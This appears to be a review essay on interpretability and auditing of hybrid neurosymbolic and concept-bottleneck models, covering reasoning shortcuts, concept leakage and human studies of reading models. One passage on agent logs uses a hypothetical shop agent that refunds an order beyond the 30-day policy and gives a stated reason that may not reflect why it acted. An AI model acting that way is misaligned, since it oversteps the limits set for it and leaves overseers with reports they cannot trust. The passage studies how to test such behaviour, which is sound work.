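Since shortcuts come from the rules and the combinations in the data, engineers can look for them before training. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat the rules as constraints and use a solver to look for every assignment of meanings to the network's outputs that satisfies the constraints. If the intended assignment is the only solution, there are no shortcuts.

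In their simplest example, four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3. The rules require the first and fourth outputs to add up to 3, and likewise the second and third. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy both rules, because either pair can be 0 and 3, the other pair is then 1 and 2, and the digits in each pair can go in either order. Two labels can be enough to identify the correct assignment. If someone confirms that the first output means 0, two assignments remain, and a label for the second output shows which is correct.

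Such alternatives come from symmetries, which are changes of names that still satisfy the rules. An obvious test is to swap two names and check whether the rules still hold. Takemura and colleagues prove that if the intended assignment is the only one-to-one solution, every swap breaks the rules. But a shortcut can exist even when every swap breaks the rules. For example, a traffic light goes from red to green to amber and back to red, and a rule allows only this order. Swapping any two names reverses the order, which breaks the rule. A network could still call red "green", green "amber" and amber "red", and it would satisfy the rule every time.

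Searching for shortcuts is hard in the worst case. Deciding whether a set of rules is free of them is coNP-complete, and counting them is #P-complete. In practice, the solver took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmarks, though Takemura and colleagues stopped it after 10,000 alternatives. Requiring a one-to-one assignment removed every shortcut on two of the arithmetic tasks, but the solver still reached the 10,000 limit on BDD-OIA and a synthetic version of it. They also tried to repair each task by fixing the meaning of one output at a time. BDD-OIA needed 21 such fixes for 21 outputs, so the rules did almost nothing to determine what the symbols mean. No repair succeeded on the synthetic version.

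These driving results are rough. Takemura and colleagues used between two and eight invented examples for each task outside arithmetic, so the full training data might rule out many of the alternatives. Xu has a more basic objection, that their definition of a symmetry assumes all outputs share one set of values. In BDD-OIA each output is a separate yes-or-no question, and in CLE4EVR, a benchmark of rendered objects, colours and shapes have different sets of values. Padding those sets to equal size makes CLE4EVR fit the definition, but symmetries then appear to leave 90.91 per cent of pairs of solutions unexplained. With a separate set for each attribute, the figure is zero. The padded result also depends on the order in which a configuration file lists the attributes. The objection is to the definition of symmetry, so it doesn't affect the small arithmetic examples.

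Marconato and colleagues describe another tool, countrss, which estimates the number of shortcuts instead of searching for one. It also works before training, but it assumes that the network processes each object separately, because without this assumption the calculation becomes far too large.

### Checking a trained network

The direct test is to label the concepts in some images and compare the labels with the network's outputs, but the result depends heavily on the images chosen. If most pedestrians in the test set are at red lights, a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights will look fairly accurate. Testing it on fifty photographs of pedestrians at green lights would reveal the confusion.

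Some summary measures miss certain shortcuts. One such measure is concept collapse, the share of possible concept combinations that a network never reports. The network that reports every hazard as a red light uses only two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The network that swaps pedestrians and red lights would also drive at the woman with the pram, but it uses all four combinations, so its collapse is zero.

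If nobody has labelled any concepts, engineers can train several networks on the same task and compare the concepts they output. If the networks all give accurate answers but their concepts differ, that is a sign that the answers don't determine the concepts. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

If a system has learned two concepts under each other's names, comparing them with labelled examples after training and renaming them fixes the error. Renaming can't fix a network that has merged pedestrians with red lights, because a new name won't separate them.

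### Preventing shortcuts, and what it costs

Marconato and colleagues list ten ways to reduce shortcuts. Researchers have tested four of them, including concept labels, on BDD-OIA, and none removed every shortcut there. Several work on the digit tasks.

Labelling the concepts is the most direct method, but it takes a lot of work. In the worst case it requires examples of every combination, since a flexible network can fit the labels it has and still get the concepts wrong in other combinations. A version that needs fewer labels gives the network a few labelled examples of each concept and makes it classify new images by their similarity to these. If the concepts form clearly separate clusters in the network's internal representation, this removes as many shortcuts as full labelling. Even when the concepts are accurate, the answer may also depend on other information that leaks through the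 concept layer.

Labels can also come from a large pretrained model, but such models make mistakes even about basic visual concepts. Marconato and colleagues still expect pretraining to help, since a model that matches huge numbers of images to captions probably has to distinguish colours and shapes. They also cite a study in which language models wrote both the concepts and the program for a task. The models reached high accuracy with badly grounded symbols.

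Training on several tasks that share concepts is another option. If the driving network has to get both the ordinary rule and the emergency rule right, only 4 of the 27 mappings remain. All four label pedestrians correctly, but three mislabel the traffic light in some scenes with a pedestrian.

The choice of tasks makes a big difference to how many readings of the symbols fit the training data. Suppose a network reads digits one at a time and has two training examples, an image of 4 and 5 with the sum 9, and an image of 3 and 2 with the sum 5. The sums allow 60 ways of reading the four digits. Asking also whether the first digit is larger than the second reduces this to 15. Asking for the product as well as the sum, as Marconato and colleagues suggest, leaves four, because 4 and 5 can trade places without changing their sum or product, and so can 3 and 2. Marconato and colleagues say incorrectly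 that it leaves only the correct reading. Asking for the sum, the comparison and the product does leave only that one. Asking for the sum alone is also enough if two examples are added, a pair of 5s with the sum 10, and a 5 and a 3 with the sum 8.

Engineers can also restrict what the network can learn, for example by making it process each object separately. This needs no labels and removes many shortcuts, but it works only if the image divides cleanly into objects. On real roads, that requires either boxes drawn by people or another network to find the objects, which adds its own errors. Separate processing also doesn't always prevent shortcuts. If the task is to say whether two handwritten bits differ, a network that reads each bit separately can still read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and answer correctly. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning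 Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, also found that the way designers connect the rules to the network has a large effect on shortcuts.

Penalizing a system when it can't reconstruct the original image from its concepts discourages it from merging concepts, but not from swapping them. In Bortolotti and colleagues' experiments with learned rules, reconstruction and two other label-free methods didn't improve the quality of the concepts or the rules, even when combined. One of the other two methods, which trains the network to give the same concepts for altered copies of an image, did reduce merging.

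When no practical method removes the shortcuts, the system can at least show which concepts are doubtful. Ordinary hybrids don't do this, and tend to assign high confidence even to badly grounded concepts, partly because most extractors output a separate probability for each concept. Suppose a network in the two-bits task receives a 1 and a 0 but can't distinguish them. The correct way to express this uncertainty is to give half the probability to "1, 0" and half to "0, 1", both of which imply that the bits differ. But separate probabilities of 0.5 for each bit also give a quarter to "1, 1" and a quarter to "0, 0", which imply the wrong answer. Training penalises probability given to wrong answers, so it favours a confident guess.

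The BEARS method avoids this problem with an ensemble of extractors, each trained to answer accurately using different concepts from the others. Shown the woman with the pram, one extractor may output "pedestrian" and another "red light", while both output "green light". Their average is uncertain about the first two symbols and confident about the third. Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten extractors are enough in practice, though training them takes correspondingly more computation. A newer method, NeSyDM, does as well or better with a single, more elaborate network.

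Both methods show a reviewer which log entries to distrust and which concepts to pay people to label first, but neither corrects the concepts.

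## Whether the readable part makes the decision

Even if the driving network reports "pedestrian" exactly when there is one, the stop rule may have nothing to do with why the car stops. The engineers could have added a second connection from the camera network straight to the brakes, and the log would still show "pedestrian yes, red light no, stop rule applied". A reviewer could read the rule and check the concepts against a thousand photographs without noticing this connection, because the rule and the concepts are both correct.

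### Two experiments for any hybrid

The most direct test is to change the readable part and see whether the behaviour changes as it should. In a simulator, an engineer shows the system the woman with the pram and sets "pedestrian" to false. Under the rule, the car should now drive on, so if it still stops, something else is stopping it.

A companion experiment keeps the readable part fixed and varies everything else. The engineer collects images for which the network reports neither a pedestrian nor a red light. The rule gives the same answer for all of them, so if the car stops for some, it is using information other than the concepts. A car with a bypass that reacts only to dogs would respond as expected when the engineer edits the concepts, but photographs of dogs would reveal the bypass.

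Almost any disturbance to a network changes some of its outputs. The engineer should therefore write down the expected result of each edit before making it, and make random edits of the same size for comparison. The expected result depends on how the readable part connects to the rest of the system.

| Role of the readable part | Example | What a reviewer learns by reading it | What stays hidden |
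|---|---|---|---|
| All information passes through it | Camera network reports concepts, stop rule decides | How the symbols lead to the decision | How the network arrived at the symbols |
| It filters or overrides outputs | Software blocks "proceed" when "pedestrian" is true | Which outputs are impossible | Why the network prefers one permitted output to another |
| It shapes training only | Training penalises breaches of the stop rule | What the designers wanted | Whether the network learned it |
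| It handles some inputs | A linear model takes the clear cases, a random forest the rest | How the clear cases come out | How the other cases come out |
| It records or narrates | An agent's tool log and written reasons | What the system did | Why it did it |

### Decisions that pass through named symbols

A reviewer learns most from a readable part that sits between the network and every decision. Paul and colleagues give an example with six handwritten bits that form two three-bit numbers. A network reads each bit separately, and a rule decides whether the first number is greater than the second. For 000 and 101 the answer is no, and the first bit of each number is enough to explain it. The first number starts with 0, so it is at most 3, and the second starts with 1, so it is at least 4. Their software then only has to explain why the network read those two images as it did.

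This works because the network passes on only a 0 or a 1 for each image. Many concept bottleneck models pass on more. One in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) grades the severity of arthritis from concepts such as "bone spurs" in an X-ray. By definition, the prediction depends on the X-ray "entirely through the bottleneck". But the bottleneck usually consists of scores between 0 and 1, and a score can hold far more information than a yes or no.

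#### What a score of 0.62 can carry

Suppose a model of this kind grades arthritis as mild or severe using only one concept, "bone spurs". Its network has learned to raise the "bone spurs" score whenever it detects a badly narrowed joint, and its final layer outputs "severe" if the score is above 0.75. Two patients both have bone spurs, but only the second also has a badly narrowed joint. The network scores the first 0.62 and the second 0.91, so the model grades the first as mild and the second as severe. Someone reading the scores would think the network was just less confident that the first patient had bone spurs.

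The true value of the concept is "yes" for both patients, so a final layer that received only the true value would have to give them the same grade. If half of all patients with bone spurs have severe arthritis, it would be right half the time, but with the scores it can be right every time. Researchers call this leakage: the "bone spurs" score also carries information about the joint, which has no named concept, to the final layer.

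Ordinary training can produce leakage without anyone intending it. When engineers train both halves of the model together, they minimise

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. Suppose every patient in the training data has bone spurs, and both errors are the usual negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth. Scoring everyone 0.91 costs 0.09 per patient in concept error. Scoring half of them 0.62 raises the average to 0.29, which is 0.19 more. But it can cut the error in the answer from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to almost nothing. So leakage pays unless λ is above about 3.6. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used a λ of 1 for X-rays and 0.01 for photographs of birds, the same values as the original work.

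Leakage also interferes with correction. If a doctor confirms the model's finding that the first patient has bone spurs and sets the score to 1, the model changes its grade from mild to severe, even though the finding is the same.

#### How researchers found it

Margeloiu and colleagues trained an X-ray model for arthritis on one of its ten concepts at a time. When both halves of the model were trained together, its error rose only from 0.42 with all ten concepts to between 0.44 and 0.50 with one. A model given the true value of the same concept did much worse, with errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The jointly trained model must therefore have been passing along information about the arthritis beyond the concept itself, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that it had no real bottleneck. Models whose halves were trained separately had errors about as high as the model given the true values,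 which suggested separate training as a remedy.

That remedy was incomplete. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", using data that contained no 4s or 5s. After that training was finished, they trained a second network to tell from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. Both concepts were false for every digit, so accuracy should have been 50 per cent, but it was 69 per cent. A score for "is 4" depends on how much the digit resembles a 4, so it also reveals something about the shape of a 7 or a 9.

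In another experiment, the task was to say whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. When those two concepts disagree, the answer depends entirely on the third number. The true concepts therefore allow an AUC of at most 0.875, yet a jointly trained model reached 0.999.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) shows that leakage can also occur through the comparison between two scores. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, so neither concept separates them. But a network can score "fur" slightly above "tail" for every cat and slightly below it for every dog, so the final layer can tell them apart by which score is higher. A hard bottleneck prevents this by passing on only a yes or no for each concept. Hard models are usually less accurate, partly because the list of concepts is incomplete.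 They may also predict each concept independently, which allows impossible combinations such as an animal with both fur and scales.

#### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared three hard and three soft models on three sets of images. The hard models leaked almost nothing, while the soft ones leaked on all three sets.

| Images | Concepts per class | Hard models, accuracy | Soft models, accuracy | Ordinary network, accuracy |
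|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 0.56 | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 0.25 | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 4 | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a model trained on the true concepts gets about 12 per cent of the answers right. The soft models get more than 70 per cent right, so most of their accuracy must come from something other than the concepts' true values. They still predict the concepts with 98 or 99 per cent accuracy, so an auditor who checked only whether the concepts were correct would rate these models almost perfect.

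On the bird data, hard models avoid leakage and are about as accurate as the others. The number of concepts per class doesn't fully explain the difference between datasets, because hard models lose accuracy on Pascal-Part, which has the most. Pascal-Part's concepts are coarse body parts that many classes share.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best possible with true concepts. By that measure, the soft models on PartImageNet leak about 60 percentage points, if the 12 per cent is close to the best possible. Alshami and colleagues use a measure that looks at each concept separately:

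leakage of a concept = share of the uncertainty about the answer that its score removes − share that its true value removes

Negative results count as zero. In a group of patients who all have bone spurs, the true value removes none of the uncertainty about severity and the score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1. Because the measure averages over single concepts, it can miss information that lies in the pattern across several scores, as in the cats and dogs example.

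A low leakage score doesn't show that the concepts make the decision. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.0017 for a model called ECBM, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck. ECBM's score is low because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so nothing leaks through them. Editing the concepts would immediately reveal that the model doesn't use them.

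*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a stricter test. It retrains each model with concept labels taken from other images, so that a label such as "bone spurs" has nothing to do with the X-ray it is paired with. A model that still predicts accurately must be leaking other information through the concept layer, using it as an ordinary hidden layer despite the concept names. One design that doesn't need human concept labels leaked strongly. The paper's own model, which accounts for how concepts depend on each other, showed no sign of leakage.

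Researchers have also tried to prevent leakage without rounding every score. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* restricts which concepts may influence which answers, so that "fur" can't affect a class it has nothing to do with, and reports less leakage as a result. A popular alternative improves accuracy by representing each concept with a long list of numbers instead of a single score, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that such lists tend to leak more. Rounding doesn't fully prevent leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together capture a surprising amount about a handwritten digit.

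#### Whether some leakage is acceptable

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that designers should allow some leakage, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If nobody has labelled "scales", a model restricted to the labelled concepts will have trouble recognising reptiles. The paper proposes letting the missing information through, but adding a training penalty for wrong answers when all the named concepts have their true values. This pushes the final layer to respond properly to the named concepts.

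In one experiment on bird photographs with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 extra unnamed signals got 73.3 per cent of species right, while a strict model without them got 47.6 per cent. The two predicted the concepts about equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five signals with the largest weights for each species in the two models. With an added penalty in training, on average 4.3 of the five were the same, almost as many as between two training runs of the strict model. Without the penalty, only 2.0 were the same.

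This is good evidence that the leaky model uses its named concepts sensibly, but it doesn't show how much the 500 unnamed signals contribute. Hundreds of small weights can easily add up to more than five large ones. On at least a quarter of the photographs, the leaky model was right and the strict one was wrong, and the unnamed signals are the most likely reason.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model can't fully explain its predictions either when concepts are missing. For an auditor, that conflates two questions. The strict model's concepts may not explain why the bird is a sparrow, but they completely explain why the final layer answered "sparrow". But few people would want to deploy a strict model that is wrong more than half the time, so the practical choice is often between a leaky model and an entirely opaque one.

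In that case it helps to keep the unnamed information separate and measure it. Havasi and colleagues put it in a side channel next to a hard bottleneck and define

completeness = information the concepts give about the answer ÷ information the concepts and the input give together

A completeness of 1 means that the concepts capture everything relevant, and 0.6 means that 40 per cent of the useful information is available only outside the concepts. The operator can turn off the side channel for decisions that need a full explanation, but this reduces accuracy somewhat.

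### Language models with named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply the same idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model, Steerling-8B, comes from the company Guide Labs. It has a library of more than 33,000 named concepts, which the developers compiled from millions of documents. The concept layer sits just before the step that chooses the next word, and the contributions simply add up:

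score of a word = sum of the named concepts' contributions + contribution of the unnamed remainder

A reviewer can therefore see exactly how many points each concept added to a word's score. Suppose a word scores 6, with 1.5 points from the concept "traffic law", 0.5 from "emergency" and 4 from the remainder. Two thirds of the score then comes from no named concept, so the size of the remainder matters as much as the list of concepts. Madsen and colleagues report that in larger models, more of the prediction passes through the named concepts. They also report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

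Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, edited Steerling-8B's concepts in a medical test of whether the model could spot patients who needed urgent help. It recognised 47 of 132 urgent cases written by a doctor and missed the other 85. For each case, the researchers picked the 20 concepts whose activity differed most between recognised and missed cases of that type, then set those concepts' activity to various levels.

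The best result came from turning these concepts off, which fixed 17 of the 85 missed cases but spoiled 25 of the 47 correct ones. If the concepts had worked as signals of danger, turning them off should have made the model miss more cases and fix none. Turning off random concepts fixed 26 and spoiled 29, which is not significantly different, so an observer couldn't have told the supposedly meaningful edits from the random ones by their results.

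The named concepts may still affect the model's answers despite these results. Basu and colleagues chose the concepts by a statistical comparison, not by name, so they didn't test whether a concept does what its name suggests. They describe the library as medical, but Madsen and colleagues drew it from web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing. Basu and colleagues also mention turning off random sampling of words only for two other methods, so chance may have flipped some answers here. A better test would pick concepts by name, write down the expected effect of each edit, and repeat every case many times.

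Readable features that have little effect are common elsewhere too. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined features that a separate program extracted from large vision-language models. About 20 per cent of them (13,022) stood for clear concepts but barely influenced the output.

### Rules that filter and rules that only train

Bortolotti and colleagues distinguish hybrids in which the logic guarantees consistent outputs from those in which it only steers the network towards them. A reviewer who sees the same rule in both kinds can easily overestimate its effect in the second kind.

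A filter guarantees that the system never takes an action the filter blocks. Suppose the driving network scores "proceed" at 0.9 and "stop" at 0.1. If "pedestrian" is true, the filter blocks "proceed" and the car stops. Anyone who reads the filter knows that the car never proceeds while that symbol is true. When the symbol is false, the filter allows both actions and the network's scores determine which one the car takes, so reading the rule doesn't help predict what the car will do.

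Counting how often the filter changes an action is therefore useful. If it does so in 2 per cent of frames, the network alone determines the action in the other 98 per cent. A count of zero could mean that the network drives so well that the filter has nothing to correct, or that the symbol "pedestrian" never comes on. Simulated scenes with pedestrians in the road would show which explanation is right.

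A rule used only in training gives no guarantee. Engineers add a penalty for breaking it to the usual training error:

error in the action + λ × probability that the rule is broken

Let p, r and s be the network's probabilities for "pedestrian", "red light" and "stop". If they are independent, the stop rule is broken with probability

[1 − (1 − p) × (1 − r)] × (1 − s)

In the example of the woman with the pram, p = 0.97, r = 0.04 and s = 0.1. The car will probably drive on, and the probability of a breach is 0.87. The network can reduce this probability to 0.10 by learning to stop, which raises s to 0.9. It can also reduce it to 0.08 by no longer reporting the pedestrian, which lowers p to 0.05. The second solution satisfies the rule slightly better but is much more dangerous. Training on the right actions discourages this solution, but the penalty alone doesn't.

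After training, the engineers may leave the rule out of the finished system. Changing the rule then has no effect on the car until someone retrains the network. The rule is evidence of what the designers wanted, but a reviewer has to test the network on new images to measure how often it breaks the rule.

### Models that are readable for some inputs

Some hybrids divide the cases between a readable model and an opaque one. In *Transparency Promotion with Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors*, Rafique, Wang and colleagues (2020) give each possible answer its own linear model, which produces a score. If one answer's score beats all the others by a large enough margin, the system gives that answer. Otherwise, it sends the case to a black box. They define the system's transparency as the share of cases that the linear models handle.

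In the main example, the task is to predict which of five illness categories, including "no illness", applies to a child, using Indian survey data on matters such as feeding and breastfeeding. A random forest alone was right in 66.0 per cent of cases. The combined system was right in 66.4 per cent, with a transparency of 77.7 per cent, so the readable part didn't reduce accuracy. On two of the other three datasets, however, accuracy fell steadily as transparency rose.

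Transparency of this kind measures how many cases a reviewer can follow, but not which ones. The linear models handle the cases with a clear winner and the forest handles the doubtful ones, which are often the cases people most want explained. Out of 1,000 children, about 777 would get a readable prediction and 223 an opaque one. If the linear models were right for 70 per cent of their cases, the forest would need to be right for only 54 per cent of the rest to give the same overall accuracy. The two published figures are consistent with that split and many others.

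The measure also treats every case as equally important. A hospital might find that the cases sent to the black box include nearly all the children with a dangerous infection. The share of cases sent to the black box can change even if the model doesn't, because a clinic with a larger proportion of unusual patients will send more of its cases there. A reviewer should ask for separate accuracy and transparency figures for each kind of case that matters.

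It also doesn't measure how readable the linear models are. Rafique and colleagues limit the number of inputs in each model and report that number separately. They also surveyed 71 people about which kind of model they would choose. Most of those who passed a screening question said they would accept some loss of accuracy to get an interpretable model, but the survey didn't test whether they could use one to find a mistake.

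If a system is 80 per cent transparent, a reviewer can follow four cases out of five from start to finish and can't follow the fifth at all. If it is 80 per cent complete, the concepts supply four fifths of the useful information overall, but any single decision may depend on the remaining fifth.

### Plans and logs of language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out a task by calling software tools one after another, and usually leaves a long and very readable record. Suppose a shop's agent handles a refund request in three steps:

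1. It looks up order 4471. The result is that the parcel arrived 40 days ago.
2. It looks up the refund policy. The result is a limit of 30 days.
3. It issues a refund for order 4471. The payment succeeds.

Before the last step the agent writes: "The customer reports damage, so the time limit does not apply."

If ordinary software outside the model writes the log, the log is a reliable record of which tools the agent called, in what order, with which arguments and what results. A reviewer can be sure that the agent looked up the 30-day limit before it paid. If the agent writes its own summary instead, the reviewer has to check even these facts.

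The log doesn't establish why the agent issued the refund. The agent wrote down a reason, but a language model's stated reasoning may not match its computation. The agent might have issued the refund because the customer was angry, or because it grants nearly every request.

A reviewer can test the stated reason by restoring the situation just before the third step, deleting the customer's sentence about damage, and running the agent 20 times. The reviewer then runs it another 20 times with the sentence left in. Both versions need repeated runs because agents often behave differently from one run to the next. If the agent refunds the money in 19 of 20 runs either way, the sentence made little difference. If deleting it cuts the refunds from 19 to 2, the stated reason is at least partly right. Editing a finished log doesn't test the reason, because the agent has already acted.

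An agent may also write a sensible plan and then ignore it, so the engineer should test the plan the same way, by changing a step and seeing whether the agent's actions change with it. A workflow graph sets out the permitted sequence of steps. If software enforces the graph, it acts as a filter, and the agent can't issue a refund before it has checked the policy. If the graph is only part of the model's instructions, the agent may depart from it. Even an enforced graph can be too loose. The refund above follows the sequence "look up, check, pay", although the purchase was past the limit.

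#### Finding the step that caused a failure

In a long record, an error may become visible long after the step that caused it, and in a team of agents the two steps may belong to different agents. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could find the cause from the log. Their dataset, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People labelled each failure with the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success.

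The best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for naming the agent at fault and 14.2 per cent for naming the step. Showing the model the whole log worked better for finding the agent, while going through it step by step worked better for finding the step. The models tested included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which are far behind those of late 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to what a current model could do. They do show that the cause of a failure can be hard to find even with a complete log in plain language.

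An engineer can also use the definition of the decisive step to check an answer, by correcting the suspected step, rerunning the agents from there, and seeing whether they now complete the task. Checking every step in a 50-step log, with ten reruns each, would take 500 runs. A model or person that could reliably narrow the search to five steps would reduce that to 50, even without identifying the decisive one.

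## Experiments on predicting readable models and catching their mistakes

Even if a readable rule does make the decision, it is useful only to an auditor who can work with it. Researchers have tested whether people can predict a model's output, find a change that flips it, and notice when it is wrong. People who do well at one of these tasks can do badly at another.

A model from the experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues is small enough to illustrate all three. It estimates the price of a flat on New York's Upper West Side:

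price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Anyone can work out this model's prediction by hand. For a flat with one bathroom and 788 square feet, it is $878,000. It is also easy to find a change that would raise the predicted price above $1 million. Either another bathroom or another 123 square feet would be enough.

Noticing a model's mistake is different from predicting its output. The model prices a 726-square-foot flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms at $1,516,000, because it adds the full value of every bathroom however few bedrooms there are. The arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to know something about flats to see that the price is wrong.

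### Predicting what a model will do

Slack and colleagues gave each of 1,000 participants a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a neural network with three hidden units. The data were invented and the inputs were named with letters, so general knowledge did not help. Participants worked out the output for one input, then again after a small change to it. Guessing would get each answer right 50 per cent of the time and both right 25 per cent of the time. The table covers the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried to answer correctly.

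| Model | Output right | Output right after a small change | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Participants clearly did best with the tree, but they still got almost a quarter of the answers wrong, even though they only had to follow a flowchart. With the network, some people spent more than half an hour filling in the calculation, and their answers about the changed input were not reliably better than guessing.

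People can also predict a model's output well if the model is a short weighted sum. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments and publicly registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. In each experiment, everyone who had a model saw the same flats and the same predicted prices, which were rounded to hide small differences between the models. The model used either two inputs or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. Differences in behaviour therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

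In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw two coefficients predicted the model's price better than the other groups did, by about 0.9 standard deviations. The difference was about 1.0 standard deviations in the second experiment, in which 750 people saw the same flats at a tenth of the price, closer to typical American prices.

People who saw all eight coefficients did worst, even worse than those who saw none. So showing the model helped with two inputs but hurt with eight, and eight is very few compared with the thousands of conditions in a typical boosted ensemble. One of the eight coefficients may have been especially confusing because it lowers the price for each extra room, which looks like a mistake but only offsets the credit for bedrooms and bathrooms.

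Whether people can predict a model's output more easily from a decision tree or a weighted sum depends on the data and on whether they can still see the tree or sum. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained neural networks to sort wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, using six measurements for each. They then gave 340 people an approximation of one network as a small decision tree, a set of weights, or a mixture of the two. The answers were labelled "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about wine or mushrooms. Each person tried to predict the output in 40 trials and to flip it in another 40, with the approximation sometimes visible and sometimes hidden. The paper reports 27,600 trials in total.

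People who could see the tree predicted the network's answer correctly 78.7 per cent of the time for mushrooms and 74.8 per cent for wines. When they had to work from memory, they were right 63.9 per cent of the time for both. People given weights did about equally well whether they could see them or had to remember them. The tree therefore led to better predictions than weights for mushrooms only when people could see the explanation (78.7 per cent against 65.6), and weights led to better predictions for wines only when people worked from memory (72.3 per cent against 63.9).

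Bin Rawshan and colleagues point out that mushroom edibility depends less linearly on the measurements than wine quality does, which suits a tree, and that the mushroom tree was slightly smaller. Making the trees one level deeper, or using six weights instead of three, had no significant effect.

Weights may be easier to remember because people don't need the exact numbers. In a preliminary study with 24 students, some noted which measurements pushed the answer each way and judged by eye whether those measurements were high or low. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found something similar in a pilot. Before seeing the model's price for a new flat, people who had seen its two coefficients on earlier flats gave first estimates that were closer to that price. Being easy to remember matters for a nurse who has to recall a scoring rule, but hardly at all for an auditor who has the file open.

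These figures also come only from people who passed a short test on how to read the display. Another 300 people, nearly half of those who tried, failed the test and were excluded.

Even people with technical training can misread the order of rules. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, tested 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning on two approximations of a model for diabetes risk. One was a decision tree with 31 nodes and the other a much shorter rule list. When a question about the list required them to see that only the first three lines mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, 65 per cent answered correctly, compared with 91 per cent on the corresponding question about the tree.

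The students did better with the tree across the diabetes questions, despite its size. The questions differed between models, because each needed a single right answer for its own model, and students were told to skip any they couldn't answer in a minute or two. An auditor with more time would probably do better. But Lakkaraju and colleagues had found the same trouble with rule order in a different group of people, so it is unlikely to be an accident of these questions.

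### Finding a change that flips the output

In the flipping task, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked people to pick one measurement and change it as little as possible so that the network would give the other answer. People did much worse at this than at prediction. On wines, they succeeded 43.6 per cent of the time with weights and 26.8 per cent with a tree. On mushrooms, success rates didn't differ significantly between the two formats.

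One student in the preliminary study used the tree to classify a wine as Type 2 because its alcohol (13) was above 11, its vinegar taint was below 0.56, and its sulphates (0.77) were above 0.5. Lowering the sulphates to just under 0.5 would change the tree's answer to Type 1. But the researchers scored the change by the network's answer, which may stay the same when a value just crosses the tree's threshold, because the tree only approximates the network. People with trees made smaller changes than people with weights, probably because they were aiming at a remembered threshold, so this mismatch would have lowered their scores more.

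The same small change would work in a hybrid system whose tree makes the decision, so the 26.8 per cent probably understates how well people could flip the output of a real structural component, though the experiment can't show by how much.

Other errors would remain. Some students always altered the measurement at the top of the tree, which sends the wine down another branch but doesn't guarantee a different answer. Others repeated their previous change. Using a computer simulation of their participants, Bin Rawshan and colleagues attributed about 43 per cent of the flipping trials with trees to this repetition.

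Flipping a model's output is harder than predicting it because the reader has to compare several routes instead of following one. But a program can easily do this for a single tree or weighted sum, so reviewers of such models have little reason to do it by eye.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

The flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms was the main test of whether people would catch a large mistake. Participants saw the model's price, about $1.5 million, and then gave their own. In the first experiment, those who could see the coefficients gave prices about $37,000 closer to the model's than those who couldn't, so they corrected the mistake less.

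The table converts the published test statistics for all four experiments into standard deviations of people's answers. A negative number means people corrected the model less when they could see its coefficients. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Experiment | Procedure | Effect of visible coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,250 people) | Predict the model's price, see it, then give your own | −0.19 |
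| 2 (750 people) | The same, with prices cut to a tenth | −0.34 |
| 3 (1,000 people) | Give your own price before hearing of any model, then revise it | −0.01 |
| 4, no warning (397 people) | See the model's price, then give your own | −0.37 and −0.35 |
| 4, with warning (403 people) | The same, with a message that the flat is unusual | 0.00 and −0.16 |

The fourth experiment has two figures because it added a second flat, with three bathrooms in only 350 square feet. The effects are statistically significant only in the first two experiments and in the fourth without a warning.

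The harm also seems to depend on the mistake being glaring. The two-input model priced a flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms at $1.19 million, but it sold for $649,000. Showing people the model's coefficients did not significantly change how far they moved from its price for this flat in any of the first three experiments.

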